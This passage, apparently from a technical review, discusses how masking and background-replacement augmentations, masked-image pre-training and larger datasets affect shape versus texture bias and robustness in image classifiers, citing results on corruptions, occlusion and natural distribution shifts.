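The balanced network was also more robust to image degradation. On Gaussian blur, its accuracy declined about as gradually as people's. Across 16 other degradations at high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on defects such as pixelation. The weather effects were rain, drizzle, snow and an icy window. The tests did not include fog or reduced contrast, the corruptions on which networks that ignore weak detail did worse in Yin and colleagues' experiments, so they may have missed the method's main drawback.

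The balanced network resisted crafted noise better than an ordinary network did, but the noise was mild. The strongest PGD and FGSM attacks changed each input by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store. Adversarially trained networks also resisted these attacks well, but they took 4.6 times as long to train and were only about half as accurate under salt-and-pepper noise. Some of the protection probably doesn't depend on the developmental schedule, because Rusak and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attacks with the same 0.001 limit from 18% to 28% by training it on images with plain Gaussian noise.

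## Training on images with parts masked or replaced

A network can learn to recognise dogs by their faces and make little use of the legs, tail or outline. If some training images hide the face, the network has to use the rest of the dog to classify them correctly. Several augmentation methods use this idea, and they make networks more accurate and better at recognising partly hidden objects. But a mask over part of a dog covers its fur as well as its outline, so there is no obvious reason for masking to make a network switch from texture to shape.

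### Four ways to hide part of an image

The simplest method is Cutout. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) covered a randomly placed square of each training image with the average colour. An early version covered the regions that activated the network most strongly, often heads, legs or wheels, but random squares worked just as well. The best square was 16 pixels wide for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. For CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it was 8 pixels wide, probably because small details matter more when classes are similar.

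In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) filled a random rectangle in each training image with random pixel values, with a probability of one half. The rectangle covered between 2% and 40% of the image. This reduced a small ResNet's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.17% to 4.31%. When they instead scattered a similar number of random pixels over the whole image, the error rose to 6.52%. A rectangle can hide a whole part of the object, such as the head, whereas scattered noise damages fine detail everywhere but leaves every part recognisable.

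*Hide-and-Seek* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018) divided each training image into a grid, for example 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels, and hid each square with a probability of one half, so it could hide several separate parts at once. It made a new random choice each time the image came up in training, and filled the hidden squares with the average colour of the training images, because a filter's output on that colour equals its average output on real photographs. The later layers therefore receive roughly the same level of input in training as in use, when nothing is masked.

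Blank squares waste part of each training image. CutMix, which Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) introduced in *CutMix*, fills the rectangle with the same region of another training photograph and mixes the two labels:

$$\tilde{x} \;=\; M\odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde{y} \;=\; \lambda\,y_A + (1-\lambda)\,y_B$$

Here M is 1 where the first photograph stays and 0 where the second replaces it, and λ is the share of the area that stays. Suppose a patch from a photograph of a dog covers 30% of a photograph of a cat. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the patch is about 123 pixels wide and high. The label is 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog", and the loss is lowest when the network gives the two classes those probabilities.

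The table shows one result for each method. The first two rows are for the same type of wide ResNet.

| Method | Replacement for the hidden pixels | Label | Test images | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | average colour | unchanged | CIFAR-10 | 96.13% | 96.92% |
| Random Erasing | random values | unchanged | CIFAR-10 | 96.20% | 96.92% |
| Hide-and-Seek | average colour | unchanged | ImageNet | 76.15% | 77.20% |
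| CutMix | part of another photograph | mixed by area | ImageNet | 76.32% | 78.60% |

Yun and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with Cutout, which reached 77.07% accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, Cutout alone did not reduce a large network's error of 16.45%, while CutMix reduced it to 14.47%. Much of CutMix's advantage comes from the mixed label, since the error fell only to 15.89% when each image kept only the label of the photograph that covered more of it.

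CutMix also raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack from 8.2% to 31.0%, while Cutout raised it only to 11.5%. Mixup, which blends two whole photographs and their labels without hiding anything, reached 24.4%, so most of this protection probably comes from mixing images and labels rather than from masking. FGSM is a fairly weak attack, and the networks might do much worse under a stronger one such as PGD.

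### Does masking change the cue?

In the two-cue example, an ordinary cat had a texture reading of 3 and a shape reading of 1. Suppose a mask hides half the cat and halves both readings, to 1.5 and 0.5. Texture is still three times as strong, so the weights grow in the same ratio and the classifier still follows texture. Repainting, by contrast, stops texture from predicting the label.

Masking changes the balance between parts of an object. Suppose a cat's head gives a reading of 3 and its body gives a reading of 1, and every training image hides one or the other. When the mask covers the head, only the body's weight can reduce the loss, so that weight grows until the body alone is enough to identify the cat.

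In real photographs, masking part of a dog may weaken shape cues more than texture cues, because the visible fur looks much like the hidden fur, but the visible outline does not repeat the hidden part. Masking could therefore even favour texture. In CutMix, the pasted patch may also contain only fur or lawn and still add 0.3 "dog" to the label. Small random crops raise texture bias in much the same way. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that erasing a rectangle usually preserves the object's overall structure, which a crop may not.

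Few measurements are available to settle the question. The most direct is by Hermann and colleagues, who found that a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% when trained with Cutout and 19.5% without it. With Cutout, the network classified 12.3% of the cue-conflict images by shape, up from 11.7%, and 45.2% by texture, down from 48.4%. Most of the small increase in shape bias therefore came from fewer classifications by texture.

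There is even less evidence on the other three methods, because their developers tested accuracy, occlusion and object localization rather than shape bias. The modern training recipe for ResNet-50 includes CutMix and left shape bias almost unchanged, but it has so many other changes that nobody can tell how much CutMix contributed.

The evidence is better that masking makes networks use more of the object. In a CNN that averages its feature maps, researchers can calculate how much each position adds to a class score and draw a box around the most important region. Singh and colleagues gave AlexNet the correct class and counted a box as right if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. Hide-and-Seek raised the share of correct boxes from 54.9% to 58.8%. Without it, the important region was often only an animal's face, and with it the region included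 more of the body. On photographs of birds, where the network also had to name the species, CutMix raised ResNet-50's localization score from 49.4% to 54.8%.

DeVries and Taylor likewise found that Cutout increased the number of strongly active features in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18. These results don't require the network to use shape, since the fur on a dog's back is as useful as the back's outline for enlarging the box. I think masking most likely makes a network add up evidence from more patches without much changing how it uses each one.

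### Recognising partly hidden objects

Networks trained with masks are more robust when something blocks part of an object. When Zhong and colleagues covered half of each CIFAR-10 test image with random pixel values, training with Random Erasing raised accuracy from 25.0% to 43.6%. The test used the same kind of rectangle as the training, but the benefit can extend to unfamiliar masks. Yun and colleagues found that CutMix helped with blank areas almost as much as Cutout did, although only Cutout's training images contained them.

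Vision transformers tolerate far more occlusion than ordinary CNNs do. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 squares and blacked out a random selection. With half the squares missing, ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing, while DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, still reached 70%. With 90% missing, a larger version, DeiT-B, reached 37%. Transformers also did better than CNNs when the researchers removed mainly the object or mainly the background.

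The transformers' internal features also changed much less. With half the squares missing, the correlation between the features for the original and altered images was 0.77 in DeiT-B and 0.13 in ResNet-50. Attention may explain part of this, because Naseer and colleagues found that the transformers' deeper layers concentrated on the squares that remained visible. A CNN's filters apply the same weights everywhere, including to the black squares and their edges.

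The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, though. DeiT's standard training uses both Random Erasing and CutMix, which remove or replace parts of images, and an ordinary ResNet-50's training does not. The black squares were also the same size as the patches that the transformers divide an image into. Masks that line up with those patches leave the other patches intact, whereas a CNN receives an image full of artificial edges.

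Naseer and colleagues considered whether texture bias could explain the robustness, since a texture is recognisable from any piece of it. They rejected this explanation because DeiT-S has more shape bias than ResNet-50. But DeiT-S could still rely heavily on local evidence. With 90% of an image missing, only about 20 small squares remain, and they can contain little of an object's outline. A network that classifies over a third of such images correctly must be very good at using small pieces, whether of texture or of shape.

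### Replacing the background

Hiding part of an object can also make a network rely more on the object's surroundings. Singh and colleagues give the example of a network trained to recognise fences. When Hide-and-Seek covered parts of the fence, the house behind it was still a useful clue, so the network learned to use that as well.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks depend on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They then covered the object in each image with strips of that image's background and trained networks on the resulting images. These networks classified roughly 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

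They then pasted objects onto other backgrounds. The next table shows the accuracy of three ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs, one on objects with backgrounds from their own category, and one on objects with backgrounds from random categories.

| Test images | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on same-category backgrounds | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
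| Background from the same category | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| Background from a random category | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Black background | 63.2% | 61.7% | 74.9% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs was 20 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random category than when it came from the object's own. Both conditions contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so comparing them is fairer than comparing pasted images with ordinary photographs. Training on random backgrounds removed the difference. As with repainting, the background was still visible but no longer predicted the label.

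This training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 13 points. Most of the loss seems to come from training on cut-and-pasted images rather than from giving up a useful cue, because the network trained on same-category backgrounds lost 11 points even though its backgrounds still predicted the label. Cleaner methods of replacing backgrounds might therefore avoid much of the loss.

More training photographs and a wider range of classes may help too. For networks trained on all of ImageNet, switching from same-category to random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points, and the drop tended to be smaller for more accurate networks. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this. In their experiments, finer classes reduced the drop only slightly, and more images hardly reduced it at all. Training on crafted noise didn't help.

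Even networks with good average accuracy can fail on particular backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network assign the background's category instead of the object's. One background from an insect photograph caused this error for about half of the objects that were not insects.

In one comparison, Xiao and colleagues blacked out either the object itself, which leaves its silhouette, or the whole rectangle around it. A network trained on the ordinary nine-category set scored 42% on the silhouettes and 33% on the rectangles. One trained on about four times as many images scored 56% and 34%. The differences are smaller in the paper's text than in its full results. Xiao and colleagues suggest that more data helps networks use shape. But the silhouettes also leave more of the background visible, so shape may not account for the whole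 difference.

Replacing the backgrounds of training images addresses reliance on the background, which is a different shortcut from texture bias. A network that no longer relies on the lawn behind a dog can still recognise the dog by the texture of its coat.

### Learning by filling in hidden patches

Masks can also provide the training task itself. In masked-image pre-training, a network receives an image with many patches missing and learns to predict them, without any class labels. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) compares this to training a language model to fill in missing words. A well-known version, the masked autoencoder (MAE), typically hides 75% of the patches and minimises the average squared error in the hidden ones:

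$$L \;=\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

Here H is the set of hidden patches, and x and x̂ are a patch's true and predicted pixels. After this training, researchers either add a linear readout or fine-tune the network to name objects.

Filling in masked parts of an image could favour either shape or texture. A network has to work out where a dog's head is to draw a missing ear, but it only needs to continue the surrounding fur to fill in a patch from the middle of the back, and the loss rewards it for getting the fine detail right.

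*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared masked-image training with contrastive training, which teaches a network to represent altered copies of the same photograph similarly and different photographs differently. The researchers trained linear readouts on two transformers of the same design and tested them on Stylized-ImageNet. Compared with a network trained with class labels, the contrastive network relied more on shape and the masked-image network more on texture. High-frequency random noise also harmed the masked-image network more than the contrastive one.

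Attention differed in a similar way. In the later layers of the contrastive network, patches attended to distant parts of the image, and nearly all attended to the same object outline. In the masked-image network, each patch attended mostly to nearby or similar patches. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives the same contrast for a simplified model of images, in which masked training produces varied attention patterns, while those from contrastive training collapse into global ones.

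Reconstructing pixels, rather than masking, may be what pushes these networks towards texture. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) also found less shape bias in MAE than in a contrastive network. But a variant of MAE that kept the masks and used a contrastive task had about as much shape bias as the contrastive network. Longer training also shifted the masked-image networks towards texture, perhaps because they learned to complete shapes first and fine detail later.

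Park and colleagues found that the masked-image network relied more on texture than a network trained on labels did, whereas the 2022 paper found that MAE relied on it less. Park and colleagues mainly used SimMIM, a different masked-image method, which may explain the disagreement. It is safer to conclude only that contrastive networks use shape more than masked-image ones do. That difference may come partly from the colour distortion and blur that contrastive methods such as SimCLR usually add.

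The size of the hidden patches also matters. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) trained MAEs with 75% of each image hidden and tested them with linear readouts. Patches 16 pixels wide gave 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 15.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. Both scores were lower with 8-pixel patches (62.6% and 10.7%) and with 32-pixel patches (55.5% and 9.5%). A network may fill in small gaps by continuing the nearby pattern, while large gaps may hide entire parts of an object. Patch size also changes how the transformer divides the image, so the masks may not be the only cause of these differences.

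Park and colleagues combined the two tasks by adding their losses. With a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive loss, the early layers used more high-frequency detail and the later layers used more low-frequency structure. Some combinations gave higher accuracy on ImageNet than either method alone, both with a linear readout and after fine-tuning, so a network can benefit from learning both fine detail and overall form.

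Like CNNs, transformers that prefer texture may still encode shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 transformers, including MAE and other masked-image models, on natural images and on versions with artificial textures. Readouts from many of the transformers were highly accurate on both, which the paper interprets as evidence that they use shape cues. The test did not put shape and texture in conflict, so it does not show which cue these networks would then follow.

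## How the retrained classifiers fare on new kinds of images

Most of the gains from retraining were measured in tests on photographs that researchers had altered by adding noise, blur or paint. In use, classifiers are given images with changes that nobody simulated, such as a new camera, an odd viewpoint or the shopfronts of another country. Augmentation helps with some of these changes, mainly those in style and sharpness, but hardly at all with others. A network's shape bias is a poor predictor of how well it will classify such images.

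### Robustness beyond accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. They call a distribution shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their natural shifts included ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, video frames, and ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by following the procedure for the original ImageNet test set.

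A network that is more accurate in general is usually more accurate on new images too, which makes robustness hard to measure. Suppose one network drops from 80% on the original test to 75% on new images, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly better on the new images, but it loses 14 percentage points instead of 5. To separate the two effects, the researchers plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinarily trained networks on both sets, rescaled the axes and fitted a straight line. They then defined a network's effective robustness as its distance above that line:

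$$\rho(f) \;=\; \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

Here β gives the accuracy the line predicts on the new images. If the line predicts 65% for a network that scores 67%, the network's effective robustness is 2 percentage points. A training method could raise this figure while making the network worse on both sets of images, so the researchers also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes accuracy on the new images. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

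Accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² = 0.95). The comparison included 86 networks trained or designed for robustness, and most of these also scored close to what their original accuracy predicted. Effective robustness is the accuracy a network achieves beyond that prediction. Among the networks that were not ordinarily trained, effective robustness to image corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For crafted noise, the correlation was −0.05. A network can therefore cope well with noise and fog without doing any better than expected on new photographs.

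ImageNetV2 is a slightly odd test of these methods, because its photographs look much like ImageNet's and people classify both about equally well. There is no obvious reason why training on noisy or painterly images should help. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that correcting for statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was assembled shrinks the usual drop in accuracy from 11–14 percentage points to 3.6. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts.

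The video frames were a partial exception. One test scores a network on its worst answer among neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to people. Networks trained on crafted noise gave steadier answers across these frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. Yet the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, because they were less accurate to begin with.

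Results on ImageNet-A differed because its collectors had kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among more accurate networks, each percentage point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight on ImageNet-A. A method that makes a network slightly more accurate on ImageNet can therefore seem to make it much more robust when it is tested on ImageNet-A.

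Training on more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and its effect was small. The best networks trained this way had an effective robustness of 1 to 2 percentage points on ImageNetV2, although some had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images had no effective robustness there. When the researchers trained networks on fewer ImageNet classes or fewer images per class, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. Evidently the number of images is not the most important factor, at least for datasets no larger than ImageNet.

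### What AugMix and DeepAugment help with

Hendrycks and colleagues thought this conclusion too pessimistic. They tested networks on images that differ from the training images in known ways: the paintings, toys and cartoons of ImageNet-R, 1,000 photographs that came out blurry, shopfronts from Google Street View, and photographs of clothes that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the clothing is hidden.

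AugMix, one of the methods tested, blends randomly altered copies of a photograph, such as rotated copies or copies with fewer colour levels. It also adds a term to the loss that penalises a network for giving different answers to a photograph and two altered copies of it.

Their new method, DeepAugment, passes each photograph through a second network that outputs a picture, such as a network built to compress or enlarge images. It randomly changes that network as it does so, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. The resulting picture still shows the same object, but with much more varied distortions than simple changes to the photograph produce. A network with a random design and random weights worked about as well, so the second network doesn't need to have learned anything about images.

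The table gives results for ResNet-50. All the figures are accuracies except the corruption error, where lower is better. A dash means the researchers did not report that test.

| Training | Corruption error (mCE) | Real blur | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 41.3% | 36.1% | 2.2% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| Repainted photographs | 69.3 | 43.3% | 41.5% | 2.0% | 70.1% | 40.7% |
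| AugMix | 65.3 | 45.6% | 41.1% | 3.8% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 45.8% | 42.2% | 3.5% | 69.5% | 40.9% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 53.6 | 48.3% | 46.8% | 3.9% | – | – |
| Crafted noise | 94.0 | 28.4% | 31.4% | 1.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet-21k first | 65.8 | 45.2% | 37.2% | 11.4% | – | – |

Every method in the table that reduced the corruption error also reduced the error on real blur, so performance on simulated corruption can predict performance on real corruption. The gains differed in size, though. AugMix and DeepAugment together cut the error on simulated blur from 65% to 45%, but the error on real blur only from 58.7% to 51.7%.

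For the shopfront test, the networks were trained on pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico. Testing them on pictures from an older camera or an earlier year made little difference, but testing them on French shopfronts roughly doubled the error. On the French pictures, only AugMix did better than ordinary training, by 1.3 percentage points, while repainting and DeepAugment did slightly worse. French shops have different buildings and window displays, and none of these methods adds new kinds of buildings to the training pictures.

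The results on clothes were similar. An ordinary network's score fell from 77.6 on familiar conditions to 55.1 on changed ones, and no augmentation raised the score on changed conditions above 57.3. Random Erasing, which hides parts of the training images, raised the score on heavily hidden clothes only from 41.2 to 42.6, while repainting, which hides nothing, raised it to 43.2.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the gains on ImageNet-R as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, since renditions have unusual textures and the successful methods distort texture. But the variety of the training images could explain the gains just as well, which is how Mummadi and colleagues explained the gains on corrupted images. Training on crafted noise raises shape bias more than almost anything else, yet it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R in these tests. Taori and colleagues, however, found that one network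 with a modified design gained 5.7 percentage points from such training.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their own comparison, AugMix and DeepAugment together had an effective robustness of 11.2 percentage points, far more than any method achieved on ImageNetV2. Augmentation can help a network classify natural images whose surfaces or sharpness differ from those of the training photographs, but it helps much less when the objects or their surroundings differ.

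### Does shape bias predict accuracy?

Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2018 that more shape bias makes networks more robust. If so, networks with more shape bias should do better on new kinds of images. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this with their 48 ResNet-50s, none of which was trained on photographs from outside ImageNet. They measured accuracy on several datasets for each kind of image and averaged the results.

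The table shows rank correlations between shape bias and accuracy, taken from Gavrikov and Keuper's summary of the study. "None" marks a correlation that could easily have arisen by chance.

| Test images | All 48 networks | Trained on crafted noise | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Corrupted images and ImageNet-A | −0.53 | −0.91 | none |
| ImageNet-R, sketches and repainted photographs | none | none | 0.41 |

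In both groups, networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. They were also less accurate overall on corrupted images, but only because of the networks trained on crafted noise. Shape bias correlated positively with accuracy only on renditions, sketches and repainted photographs, where the correlation was 0.41. That figure may be slightly too high, because some of the networks had trained on the same kind of repainted photographs used in the test.

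These correlations use plain accuracy, which probably makes shape bias look somewhat worse than it is. A network that is less accurate on clean photographs could lose less accuracy to corruption than another network and still score lower on corrupted photographs. Using effective robustness instead would correct for this. The networks trained on crafted noise also differ mainly in how strong the noise was, so their correlations of −0.91 and −0.98 may largely reflect the effects of stronger noise.

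Gavrikov and Keuper found that a network's ability to classify images from their high frequencies alone was a better predictor of accuracy. The correlation was 0.65 on ordinary photographs, 0.79 on corrupted images and ImageNet-A, and 0.53 on renditions and sketches. Even the best network recognised only 9% of the high-frequency images, but networks that use a little fine detail seem to perform better on nearly everything except images with noise crafted to fool them. The researchers warn that relying on fine detail could itself be a shortcut that many of the image collections share.

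*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that, among networks trained on images augmented in different ways, those with more shape bias were usually more accurate on images with changed styles and less accurate on noisy images. Averaging the results of the two kinds of test would hide both trends. The paper advises against trying to make networks robust by raising their shape bias.

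In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks, some trained on much larger datasets, with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The amount of training data had the biggest effect. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate on average than people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. A CNN called Noisy Student, which used 300 million extra images, beat people by a wide margin. People were still more accurate on five of the sets: sketches, edge maps, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and images without high frequencies. All five remove the usual fine texture or make it conflict with the shape.

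The researchers also compared which images each observer got wrong. Two observers who are both right 95% of the time will be right or wrong together on 90.5% of images by chance alone. Error consistency measures the agreement beyond that:

$$\kappa \;=\; \frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If these two observers actually agree on 95% of images, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47.

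The more accurate networks made more human-like errors only on the five sets where people outperformed the networks. On the other twelve, networks reached human accuracy but misclassified different images than people did. Networks of very different designs mostly made errors on the same images as one another. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that these networks learned the same shortcuts from similar training data.

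### Where shape is the worse cue

Some objects are easier to tell apart by texture. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) chose 64 classes of animals and 64 of manufactured objects from ImageNet, with about 1,300 images per class. To isolate shape, they used edge maps and a second kind of map that suppresses repetitive regions. To isolate texture, they cut the images into grids of 4 by 4, 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 patches and shuffled them. They then trained and tested ResNet-50s on one kind of image at a time.

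The networks reached 74% accuracy with texture and 69% with shape for animals, compared with 62% and 71% for manufactured objects. When the test images were corrupted, texture still gave better results for animals (28% against 25%) and shape for manufactured objects (34% against 19%). The gap shrank from 5 points to 3 for animals but grew from 9 to 15 for manufactured objects. The researchers suggest that a tool's shape follows from its function, whereas an animal's outline is less informative about its species.

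The "texture" in this experiment includes a lot of local shape. In a 4 by 4 grid, each patch is a quarter of the image's width, which is enough to hold a whole head or wheel. The results are therefore better evidence about how much the arrangement of parts matters than about surface textures such as fur.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained two networks on all 128 classes. They replaced half of one network's training images with the shape versions and half of the other's with the shuffled versions.

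| Corruption | Trained with shape versions | Trained with shuffled versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| Snow | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| Fog | 54.6% | 43.6% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 45.6% | 41.3% |

The network trained with shape versions did better on average but worse on elastic distortion, which stretches the image unevenly, and on all four kinds of blur. Qiu and colleagues argue that these corruptions disturb shape more than texture. This explanation is convincing for elastic distortion but less so for blur, which also removes fine texture.

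They found the same pattern when they split AugMix in two. A version with only colour changes, meant to encourage the use of shape, scored 46.4% on out-of-focus images. A version with only shifts, rotations and slants, meant to encourage the use of texture, scored 57.1%. On low-contrast images, the colour version scored 68.9% and the other 45.1%. A simpler possible explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that each network did well on damage that resembled its training images. AugMix blends its altered copies, so shifted copies of a photograph combine into something like a blurred one, and one of the colour operations adjusts contrast.

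The complete AugMix had the highest average, 61.5%, but did worse than one of its halves on some corruptions. The researchers' own method gives a network separate branches for shape, texture and a mixture of the two, and learns how much to weight each branch for each image. They report that it beats popular augmentation methods on corrupted images, images in different styles and ImageNetV2.

Pushing a network towards shape could do harm in medicine. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning from a 2022 study of skin-lesion classification, by Adriano Lucieri and co-authors, that medical images need several cues in combination and that a bias towards shape may be counterproductive. Two lesions can have similar outlines but differ in surface or pigment. In Burgert and colleagues' own tests, weakening fine texture had little effect on a network for skin lesions, while medical networks in general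 depended heavily on colour. The importance of texture alone is therefore uncertain, but a network that ignored everything inside the outline would be of little use to a doctor. Similar caution applies to satellite images, where networks depend more on texture.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Photographs usually contain several shortcuts. Zhiheng Li and co-authors reported in 2023 that reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. They named the effect after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

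Adding a third cue to the two-cue classifier from the beginning can show how this happens. Suppose an ordinary cat has a texture reading of 3, a background reading of 2 and a shape reading of 1, while an elephant has readings of −3, −2 and −1. After training, the weights are some positive number *a* times (3, 2, 1). A cat in front of an elephant's usual background then scores *a*(9 − 4 + 1) = 6*a*, which is positive, so the classifier correctly answers "cat".

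Suppose repainting makes texture useless, so its weight stays near zero. The other weights still grow in the ratio 2 to 1. If *b* is the new positive number, the same cat gets *b*(−4 + 1) = −3*b*, and the classifier labels it "elephant". Without the texture shortcut, it misclassifies an image it used to get right, because texture no longer offsets the misleading background.

Something similar may have happened with real photographs. Hide-and-Seek led one network to use the house behind a fence, and Geirhos and colleagues suspected that repainting made another rely on sharp edges.

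*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that researchers increasingly remove shortcuts with edited images, for example by replacing backgrounds or deleting watermarks, but any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. A network cannot find the rest from the training images alone, because two causal explanations can fit the same data perfectly but imply that different cues will still work elsewhere. Someone has to supply extra information, such as labels for the background or knowledge of which edits leave the right answer unchanged.

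According to the review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the usual tests mainly check whether a network avoids shortcuts that researchers already know about, not whether it has learned to use relevant features instead. A network that no longer follows texture on cue-conflict images would pass such a test even if it had started relying on the background, because those images do not measure reliance on natural scenery.

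The effect may not be inevitable. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, suggests that combining a weak shortcut with a strong one may make a model rely less on the strong one. The paper offers this only as a hypothesis to explain some of its results, and leaves open how shortcuts interact.

### New designs or better training?

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that more data and augmentation will never remove texture bias from feed-forward CNNs, which pass signals in one direction only. The filters respond to small areas of the image, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a global shape. On this view, retraining changes a CNN's answers but not how it works, so the bias returns on new kinds of images. Kayyam calls for new designs, such as networks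 with feedback between layers or with units that represent how parts fit into a whole.

The paper's experiment uses pictures 28 pixels wide in which every square is striped and every circle is dotted, so either shape or texture is enough to tell them apart. Networks trained on 5,000 of these pictures classified new ones almost perfectly, but they mostly followed texture when Kayyam swapped the patterns. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

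This is weak evidence that augmentation or convolution is to blame. Kayyam deliberately trained the networks without augmentation, and a vision transformer and a simple network without sliding filters also did better with texture alone. Experiments with other artificial images have given the opposite result. Hermann and Lampinen found shape easier to read out than texture, and Hermann and colleagues found that CNNs learned large letters at least as accurately as the small letters that composed them.

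A network's design can also affect how much it relies on shape. One of Kayyam's networks, a CNN modified so that fewer of its units are active at once, relied more on shape with the same training images. But the change did not help on textured versions of handwritten digits or clothes, and Kayyam does not present it as a solution.

Experiments on photographs show that training can change which cue a CNN follows. Training on repainted images made ResNet-50 classify cue-conflict images mostly by shape, and Burgert and colleagues credit a modern training recipe with making the same network much less dependent on local shape. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels, did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast images. They traced this gain to the training images, because networks trained with labels on images altered in the same way did equally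 well.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of Kayyam's claim. Training with repainted images or crafted noise did little to help ResNet-50 with the visual anagrams, which require a network to use the arrangement of parts. Vision transformers of the same general type did far better on them after training with captions than after training with labels, so training can teach some designs to use arrangement. It is uncertain whether training with captions would help a CNN as much.

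Larger training sets made CNNs far more accurate on altered images in the 2021 comparison, but they do not reliably make CNNs rely on shape instead of texture. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional unlabeled images. It was generally more accurate than the ordinary network, but its shape bias was the same, at 0.21. Some very large transformers have a strong shape bias. CLIP's ResNet-50, though trained on 400 million captioned images, did very poorly on the altered images in the 2021 comparison.

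The content of the extra images also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training first on about a billion Instagram pictures raised a large CNN's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.5% to 75.8%, whereas training first on ImageNet-21k raised ResNet-50's by about one percentage point. People post many drawings and cartoons on Instagram, while ImageNet's collectors excluded them. The first network had probably been trained on renditions, so ImageNet-R was hardly a new kind of image for it. Such training can be a good way to build a useful classifier, but the result does not show that the network would remain accurate under a change its training data did not cover.

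### Visual errors in current models

The most capable systems that accept images are now general-purpose models that answer questions, and recent tests require more than naming an object. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols.

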